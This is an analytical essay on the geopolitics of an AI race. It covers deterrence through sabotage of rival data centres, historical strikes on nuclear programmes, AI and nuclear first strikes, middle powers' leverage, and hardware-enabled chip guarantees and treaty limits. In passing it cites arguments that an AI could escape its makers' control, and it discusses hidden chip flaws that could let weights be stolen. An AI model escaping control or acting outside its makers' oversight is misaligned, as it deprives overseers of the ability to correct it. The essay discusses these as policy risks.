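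Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would have the same problem, but that doesn't help a rival decide whether to attack now. Intelligence agencies may learn a good deal about a leading developer by hacking it or recruiting its staff. This is probably enough for covert sabotage, where a mistake might do little harm, but bombing a foreign data centre would require much better evidence.

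### Where would the red line be?

Even a rival with good information would need to decide how much progress to tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. A leader could advance in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks proposes one red line, at the point where a fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, long enough for a rival to react. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Early acts of sabotage could also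 warn the leader that it had gone too far.

Writing for MIRI, Abecassis considers fully automated research far too late a point to draw the line. AI's contribution to research increases gradually, and the same model can both write ordinary software and design its successor. He would rather limit the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing power concentrated in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But these limits would also hold back many harmless uses of AI, and he acknowledges that they would delay some of its benefits.

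Sabotage meant as a warning also has to be noticed. Training sometimes fails for ordinary reasons, so a developer might blame a covert attack on bad luck and try again. If the rival reveals its role, the warning is clear, but the leader knows whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is responsible. That is reasonable for deterrence in general, but a state can't use an attack to communicate its own red line if nobody knows it carried out the attack.

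### Dispersed sites and damage that can be repaired

An attack may also destroy too little to be effective. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a leader could divide its training among many sites or move it underground. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

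Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading developers still rely on enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide or bury. Hardening them would divert time and money from the race and signal to rivals that the leader intended to go ahead despite their warnings. The RAND objection is strong if a rival wants to stop a whole country's AI industry, but weaker if the rival wants to delay one project that depends on a few large sites.

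Abecassis doubts that even successful sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. They can also switch off a data centre to prevent malicious software from damaging all its hardware. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes stopped development altogether. He notes that the sample is limited, and war games mostly reveal what the players believe.

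Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined leader. A state that stops its programme out of fear loses roughly what an attack would take from it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A leader that must guard against sabotage has fewer resources for research and may choose less alarming methods. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this will give states some years to agree on something more stable.

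By the earlier arithmetic, sabotage that delays the leader makes sense if it takes few resources or if the rival can use the delay to catch up or negotiate. A delay also helps a rival more when it is close behind. Epoch AI's average estimate puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones, so a six-month delay to American projects would nearly close the gap if China kept working at full speed. But the United States would have strong reason to sabotage China's projects in return, and equal delays on both sides would leave the gap unchanged.

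### The risk of a wider war

A rival that can see the danger and reach the target may still be afraid to attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres and so protect the leader.

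Mazarr worries more about what happens if both sides take the threat of sabotage seriously. Each would study the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. He and his RAND colleagues described the likely result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, share more information, and make their societies more resilient. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

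Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates the pressure to attack, and that an agreed escalation ladder would make the attacks smaller and easier to interpret. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. The leader's government would presumably disagree, especially if it believed its AI was for medicine and business. An agreed ladder could reduce misunderstandings between governments that already talk to each other, but it would help least in a secret, hurried race, when governments most need it.

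A crisis over something else could make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race could make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney points out that if the United States and China were already fighting, attacks on American data centres would seem much less extreme. A war over Taiwan could also slow AI by interrupting the supply of chips, even if neither side targeted a data centre.

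### What past attacks achieved

States have much more experience of attacking nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack prevented Iraq from using the reactor to make material for a bomb. However, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to use a slower and more difficult method, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from about 400 people to 7,000, though some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable. Researchers have not agreed on how long the attack delayed Iraq, because they disagree about whether it could have built a bomb with Osirak at all.

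Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts were more sceptical because Iran replaced the damaged machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The operation cost less than a war would have, and Iran did not go to war in response, so even a much shorter delay might have satisfied the attackers.

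In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme than before the strikes. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, citing its nuclear programme among their reasons.

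Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The record gives some support both to their view that attacks can buy time and to the objection that a determined state can rebuild. But in all three cases the attackers were militarily stronger than the target, which had no nuclear weapons. An attack on an AI leader would more likely come from the weaker side. A closer comparison might be China in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme but did not attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

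Data centres have also become targets in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Customers lost access to cloud services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. These sites mainly provided cloud services to businesses in the region, and no publicly known attack by a state has yet set back the training of a leading AI model. The strikes also suggest that it could be difficult to attack AI alone, since banks and other businesses may depend on the same building.

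### Before or after the lead

An ordinary AI lead would not prevent sabotage. Even a leader with five times its rival's income, the point at which Sytsma tested late intervention, would have data centres, power lines and employees that a poorer state could reach. A rival state does not need an equal economy to spy, hack or launch missiles, so it could act later than most regulators or courts.

Rivals probably have fewer ways to attack as the leader's AI improves. A leader with much better AI may find and repair weaknesses in its software before a rival can use them. That would make cyberattacks harder and leave the rival with physical attacks, which carry a much greater risk of war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent attacks altogether. This is plausible for hacking and perhaps for conventional missiles,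 but it would require defences that nobody has yet built.

Late attacks would also achieve less. Bombing data centres can destroy chips, but the leader would probably keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, and it would still have researchers or AI systems able to design the next model. If better algorithms had reduced the number of chips it needed, it could recover with a smaller data centre than the one it lost. A rival several years behind would gain little from a delay of a few months.

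Attacks are therefore most useful while the lead is still small, but that is also when rivals have the least evidence to justify attacking. Rivals might have a later opportunity when automated AI research begins, if that research takes months or years to produce superintelligence and outsiders can tell that it has begun.

The leader can shorten this period by preparing for an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening data centres. These measures would reduce the temptation to attack, but they would protect a country that intends to dominate others as well as one that doesn't.

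A state with a monopoly on AGI might itself attack its rivals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think preventive war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The leader would have the stronger forces and could attack a rival's data centres before the rival caught up.

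## What weaker states can still refuse

A leader in AI that wants to attack or coerce another state has to consider whether that state has nuclear weapons. Nine states do, and some of them, such as Russia and North Korea, are far behind in AI. Even if they can't slow the leader's AI, they may still be able to refuse its demands. Countries without nuclear weapons have milder ways to refuse, such as closing their markets or withholding electricity, minerals and machine parts.

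### Why a first strike must be almost perfect

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect this capability by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them on trucks, or putting them in hardened silos. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these missiles, block the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight.

If a rival has 200 warheads and a first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each one, about ten would survive, enough to devastate several of the leader's largest cities. If each warhead's survival is independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 28,500. Missile defence would improve the leader's odds.

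| Warheads destroyed by the first strike | Survivors intercepted in flight | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | None | 2 | 13% |
| 95% | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | None | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice, warheads are often kept together. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200. If the rival's warheads were spread evenly over ten submarines and the leader had a 95% chance of sinking each, it would sink all ten about 60% of the time. Otherwise, at least 20 warheads would survive.

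Strategists disagree about how much an imperfect strike is worth. Most academics think that even if only a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons survived, they would do unacceptable damage. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. If the governments are right, AI could make the AI leader's threats more believable well before it made a perfect strike possible.

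### The case that deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will give any state enough confidence to attack. They discuss each part of a nuclear arsenal.

AI might help find submarines by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of their wakes. But seawater blocks radar, and the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could also confuse the search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

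Missile trucks seem easier to find. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and AI could use them to shrink the area that an attacker would have to bomb. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster. None of this requires advanced AI, so a follower could protect its weapons without catching up in AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure about cyberattacks on the systems that carry launch orders. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Retaliation may not need a new order. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister can leave instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch automatically if its leaders were killed.

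Missile defence is also very expensive. Winter-Levy mentions that Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

An attacker would have to overcome all these defences within minutes, and could never rehearse the whole attack. Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would probably miss some weapons, potentially dozens of warheads. AI can also help the defender. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines and AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feed.

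### How a large lead could overcome it

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to a successful first strike has been its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can't afford to defend itself against retaliation. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the attacker could afford that defense.

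The leader could then build on a scale that nobody can afford now. Satellites could search the oceans with radar and lasers, while underwater drones followed any submarine they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors could wait in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Political leaders might then be less reluctant to order one.

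The example requires the cost of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts that it will fall only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. A leader with five times its rival's income could still win by outspending it, though cheap decoys would help the rival. Pimpale also notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that alliances may force an attacker to disable several countries' weapons at once.

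Much depends on how quickly the rival notices and adapts. Other countries would see thousands of new satellites, but they might not see an AI breakthrough in analysing images and signals that the leader already collected. The rival's trucks could become easy to find before the rival knew it needed more netting. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create such periods of vulnerability. During the Cold War, the US Navy similarly became good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, although never good enough for a disarming strike.

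If AI improves gradually, deterrence will probably outlast most other checks on a leader because defenders have cheap countermeasures. An intelligence explosion would make this much less certain. Even then, someone would have to risk the leader's cities on an AI's untested claim that it had found all of the defender's weapons. A president and several generals might well refuse, but an institution that had automated its command would have fewer people who could object.

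A frightened rival could also make its weapons more dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that the rival might build its own dead-hand system or let junior officers launch missiles. The rival could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures might preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

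### What deterrence does not prevent

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high enough to justify the risk of being destroyed in return. This gives even poor nuclear states strong protection. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, but they can do little to force it to give up anything it considers vital.

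The same reasoning limits what nuclear weapons can protect. American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib think a state with AGI might win many such wars without directly attacking its nuclear rivals. A country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory, but it might lose most of its influence elsewhere.

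Economic growth is even harder to deter. No government could plausibly threaten nuclear war because a rival's economy had grown by 30% in a year. A leader could therefore outgrow the rest of the world, as Davidson describes, without giving another state a good reason to launch. The weaker states could keep their borders and governments and still end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

Deterrence might not survive if the leader's economy grew far larger than its rival's. If an interceptor cost the same as a missile, a country 100 times richer than its rival could build 100 interceptors for every missile the rival added. The rival could then refuse the leader's demands only until the leader had used its wealth to build working defences.

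Until then, a weaker state's few surviving weapons could matter even if the leader would win a war. Delaney points out that a decisive advantage need not be overwhelming, meaning large enough for a state to achieve its aims with negligible harm to itself. A leader that risked losing one city might prefer to trade with its rival.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring political control. The United States had overwhelming military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. This is good evidence about human armies but weaker evidence about a leader with millions of loyal AI systems, which might supply the police and administrators that past occupiers lacked.

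### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It also had by far the world's strongest economy. It did not use those four years to make its lead permanent, partly because the monopoly was much less useful than it looked.

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of the period. The Department of Energy counts 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for delivering the bombs, had 22 aircraft able to carry them. It also reports that the command's maps of Soviet targets were often out of date and that some crews would have had to fly one-way missions.

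In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what the current war plan would achieve if every bomb reached its target. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that attacks on 70 urban areas could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But the attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously impair its army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe.

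Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. *The Abruptness of Nuclear Weapons*, a LessWrong post, mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann supported preventive war. According to the historian Gentile, the idea became widespread but conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first. President Truman, according to CrimeReads, repeatedly said that he had ordered the bomb's use once and never wanted to do so again.

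The United States also tried diplomacy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic energy made between July 1944 and June 1946. The best known, the Baruch Plan, would have created an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed.

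The Soviet Union was building its own bomb. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American officials had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium. This slowed the Soviet project considerably, but uranium proved fairly common, and Soviet prospectors searched for more across Central Asia. Spies in the American project supplied technical information. Stalin took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

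Most American experts expected the monopoly to last longer. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test. The test came in August 1949, 11 months after the forecast.

In April 1950, *NSC 68*, an influential National Security Council policy paper, acknowledged that American atomic power was "not sufficient by itself" to improve the country's position in the Cold War. During its atomic monopoly, the United States could have done enormous damage, but it could not easily make another great power obey.

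An AI lead could be more useful than the atomic bomb because AI can also produce wealth, run factories and improve the next AI. The leader could benefit from it every day without killing anyone, so a reluctance to kill, like Truman's, would not necessarily restrain it. The leader also would not have to wait years for a usable stockpile if it had enough chips to run many copies of its AI.

A follower may also find it harder to reach a safe level of AI than a safe number of bombs. Time's *Atomic Age*, an early article about the bomb, argued that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. The Soviet Union could therefore stay behind in numbers and still deter an attack. But an AI that can defend a bank this year may be useless against next year's attackers.

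Other differences make an AI monopoly harder to keep than an atomic one. Private companies want to sell access to their models, and rivals can learn from the models' answers. The atomic comparison is least helpful for judging when a monopoly has ended. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the Soviet test, but the Modern War Institute points out that no similar signal will reveal the first superintelligence.

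### Middle powers and the permanent periphery

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, considers what countries without a leading AI developer can still use to bargain. He focuses on "middle powers", such as Germany and Japan, which have advanced economies but little chance of competing with American AI companies. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an early version of Mythos in April 2026, the initial list of recipients included no company or government outside the United States. Leicht thinks such delays in access could become a lasting disadvantage as AI does more economically valuable work.

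A middle power might respond by subsidising its own AI companies and keeping American products out. Leicht expects this to fail. Businesses that had to use worse AI would make worse or more expensive products, so the government would have to protect them too, and then more and more of the economy. Taiwan and South Korea once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that protected itself from a leader's AI would probably be growing more slowly.

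The result would be a "permanent periphery" of countries that might be comfortable by today's standards but would have almost no influence. Those leading in AI would need little from these countries, and weaker AI is what they would need least.

Leicht wants these countries to bargain for access to AI while they can. They could offer American developers land, electricity, money and political support for data centres in return for guaranteed use of the AI that runs there. He argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for.

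That protection depends on the size of the site. If a host country had 3% of the developer's chips and the deal collapsed, the developer would lose 3% of its computing power, while the host might lose all its access to the best AI. The Fable 5 shutdown showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users. A host with 30% of the chips would be in a much better position, but few countries could supply that much electricity.

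Countries that make chips, memory or chipmaking machines have more to bargain with. Leicht suggests that they invest heavily in these industries, and that countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan do the same in advanced manufacturing, since even a very capable AI needs factories to make what it invents. He admits that none of these advantages is permanent.

### What an automated economy would still need

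A leader's dependence on other countries would change as AI and robots took over more of its industry. Some of its current imports are scarce because few people know how to make them, while others depend on geography.

| What others could withhold | Why it matters now | How automation might change this |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Foreign sales help pay for chips and research | The leader could use more of its own output to build robots, factories and data centres |
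| Land | Local opposition limits where developers can build | A large country still has plenty of land, and a government could override the opposition |
| Energy | Data centres need more electricity quickly | Robots could build power plants at home, though probably not at once |
| Minerals | China refines most of the world's rare earths | The leader could build refineries, but it would still need ore |
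| Components | A few foreign companies make parts that nobody else can | AI could help the leader copy them, after years of testing and construction |
| Legal recognition | Companies need foreign permits, contracts and property rights | The leader would need these only where it still wanted to do business |

The threat of denying market access seems likely to weaken early. A company that must repay investors needs customers, but a leader whose robots can build more robots needs foreign money mainly to buy things it can't make. Europe's power to exclude an AI developer from its market would then matter less each year.

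Minerals and specialised components could matter for longer. Physical experiments and construction take time even if AI does the design work, and a machine with thousands of precise parts may depend on suppliers in many countries. But a leader that expected an embargo could stockpile supplies and build replacements beforehand. By Davidson's reasoning, a fast-growing leader would soon make up the losses from even a very costly embargo.

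Refusing legal recognition is the easiest option for weaker states and probably the least effective by itself. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. This helped keep their claim to independence alive, but the Soviet Union controlled them for most of the next five decades. Countries could refuse to recognise a leading AI institution's claim to resources in space, but they would have no obvious way to stop it from using them.

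Suppliers therefore have the most bargaining power before the leader can replace them. The Netherlands or South Korea could more plausibly attach conditions to continued supplies than cut off the United States. They could ask for access to new models on the same day as American companies, warning of dangerous capabilities, or the right to inspect certain data centres. Refusing to expand production would also be less provocative than stopping deliveries.

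### Why coalitions are hard to hold together

Several countries together could withhold more than any one of them could alone, but each would be tempted to leave the coalition. Suppose ten countries supply a mineral, and the leader can manage with supplies from any two. The embargo works only if at least nine refuse to sell. If each country has a 90% chance of holding out in a given year, independently of the others, the embargo survives that year about 74% of the time. If the odds are the same every year, it has about a 22% chance of lasting five years.

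The leader can make those odds worse by offering the first defectors access to its best AI. That access could be worth more to a small country than its share of the benefits from restraining the leader, and the country would still get some of those benefits if the others held out. The leader can offer more as its AI becomes more valuable.

Members would also want different things. A chipmaking country might want better access to AI, while an energy exporter might want higher prices. Many middle powers would hesitate to weaken the United States if they thought China would take its place. Those that rely on the leader's army would have to consider their own safety too.

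The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 shows both the strength and the limits of a coalition. Oil prices roughly quadrupled, which did serious economic damage. But oil companies rerouted supplies from other countries to the United States, and most of the Arab producers ended the embargo after about five months, even though Israel had not met their original demand to withdraw from the territory it had occupied in 1967.

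A country that is the only supplier of a product can withhold it without persuading other countries to join in. The Dutch government has this kind of power over the most advanced chipmaking machines, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. But the leader also knows exactly which product it needs to replace, and which government to pressure in the meantime.

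## Limits built in before the lead exists

While a future AI leader still needs foreign parts or fears an attack, suppliers and rivals could use their bargaining power to seek limits that will keep working after it has pulled ahead. Such limits would be more lasting than cheaper access to AI. Once the leader no longer has that need or fear, it has little reason to agree to them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish balance-of-power guarantees from sovereignty guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping its computing power or making it share its models. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but commits it not to threaten other countries' independence. Leaders would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee, because they keep most of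 the benefits of their AI. Lagging states have reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee early, because a leader that gave up every weapon people can foresee today might invent others later, when lagging states had much less to bargain with.

The leader might agree to limits because it also fears a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that trying to build an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could provoke a war before the AI was finished, and that the AI could escape its makers' control or give a few people power over the country that built it. If so, each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the others to. This argument is weaker for a leader that expects to control its AI easily.

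| Device | Who holds it | What it can stop | How a leader could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need several states' approval | The states whose approval the chips require | Large training runs, or most use of the chips | Make or stockpile chips without the lock, or find a flaw in it |
| Model access that the developer can't revoke | The state that owns the chips running the model | A cut-off from that model | Build a much better model and keep it |
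| Treaty limit on training, with inspections | Member states and their inspectors | Training above the limit | Withdraw, or train at a hidden site |
| Joint international project | Member governments, through their votes | Uses of the project's AI that members reject | Seize the data centres on its own territory |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Whoever sets and checks its training | Coups or invasions that need the AI's help | Retrain the AI, replace it, or change the law |
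| Assets held abroad as a deposit | The country that holds them | Nothing directly, but aggression costs more | Take them back by force, or grow too rich to miss them |

### Chips that answer to several governments

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this second processor. The guarantee processor could prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing how the developer trained it.

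The processor could also enforce rules. Several governments would each have a secret key for signing approvals, and the processor would refuse a large training run unless all of them, or an agreed majority, had signed. It could also require new signed firmware every three months and stop working without it. Outsiders could then stop the leader by declining to sign, without having to raid a data centre or win a court case. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to do this often. They think a lagging state would mainly use its veto to negotiate for slower development or a share of the technology.

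The voting rule affects both how often harmless training runs are blocked and how easily a leader can get a dangerous one approved. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking a harmless run for selfish reasons. If all five must sign, the run goes ahead only 59% of the time. If any three are enough, it goes ahead 99% of the time, but a leader with a key of its own needs just two allies to approve a dangerous run.

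The same hardware could protect a follower from losing access to a model. The developer would send encrypted weights to sealed chips that the follower owns. The follower could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Foreign customers with such an arrangement could have kept using Fable 5 after the American order in June 2026. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips should always allow uses that the authorities have already approved, because otherwise a government could end access by refusing to sign the next firmware update.

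If the leader shared only one model, the follower would fall behind again once the leader trained a better one. To close the gap, the leader would have to share each new model. Chips could in principle block a model from running until other states had received it, but this probably requires a trusted third party to hold the model until then. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely have to enforce sharing by other means.

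### How close the hardware is

Nobody has built a chip like this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Export controls and physical inspections work now, and software that checks a chip's location needs only engineering. Off-switches and guarantee processors still need research. Approval by several parties is "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if a government doesn't answer a request.

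Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A government can't shorten this much in a crisis, because designers have to include the security features before they finalise a chip's layout (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). Existing protections are a poor substitute because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

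If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys, so the chip could no longer prove anything about its work. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Ansari expects that a state laboratory could still defeat the protection on a few chips, but not on thousands of them one at a time. The more serious danger is that someone adds a hidden flaw to a whole batch during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie would therefore test about one finished chip in a thousand in great detail. This has a 63% chance of detecting the flaw if 1,000 chips are compromised and a 99% chance if 5,000 are. The chance is only 0.1% if a single chip is compromised, and one may be enough to steal a model's weights.

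A leader might find it easier to use chips without locks. If every new chip had a lock from a certain date, and the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, unlocked chips would provide only about 6% of the total after three years. But that 6% would be all the computing power the world had on the starting date, and better algorithms would have made it more useful. A state with its own factories could also start making unlocked chips again. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, which would give others a chance to react. No country can yet make the most advanced chips alone.

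The chip controls closest to becoming law would apply to followers. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server that sent the signal. Nvidia, which had earlier joined other companies in calling tracking untested, announced that week that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can report where their chips are. These measures would give the American government more information about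 other countries' chips, but would give other countries no control over American ones.

### Treaty limits on training

States could also agree on a maximum size for training runs and let inspectors into one another's data centres. Barnett's plan for restraint follows a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the treaty with seven other proposals. Of the eight, only the treaty would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. It also includes approval before training, kill switches, caps on chip production and checks on where AI researchers work.

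Koopmanschap and Barten ask which of these measures would still work if smaller clusters became dangerous. They think inspectors could keep control of chips in known facilities, if necessary by cutting off the power. Tracking new chips also seems feasible while only a few companies make them. Finding existing chips would be harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A million chips could fill more than 100 sites of 9,000 each, which satellites might miss.

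Better algorithms would make these hidden sites more dangerous. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today could need fewer than 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's range, and in seven months at the fastest. This gives states a strong reason to start early. Once a treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors only have to search for the older ones, and the number of those grows each year that states wait.

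A ceiling on training would let followers catch up with the leader's models only up to that ceiling. Under the draft, countries could keep running the models they already have, so a leader with more chips could still get more work out of its models. If a treaty came after AI systems were already able to automate research, it might stop the leader's largest training runs without stopping its progress.

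Belfield suggests using the supply of chips to enforce such rules. An international agency would check how each country regulates advanced AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. This might be easier than controlling nuclear technology, because many steps in chip production have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59. The threat of losing chip imports would work well against a country with no alternative. It would be weaker against the United States, which designs most of the chips, unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to apply the same rule to the country that protects them. Belfield expects that setting up these institutions could take years or decades.

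### A project with several owners

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI advanced quickly to superintelligence. That project might become a world government in practice, so its voting rules would matter far more than those of an ordinary research programme.

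In the note, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Larger countries would get more votes, since with equal votes about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The votes would also be fixed in advance, so that no member could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. But fixed votes could become unfair. If two members began with equal populations and one grew tenfold, each of its citizens would have a tenth as much influence as a citizen of the other. Forethought would therefore make the arrangement temporary, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964. Permanent agreements replaced the original ones nine years later.

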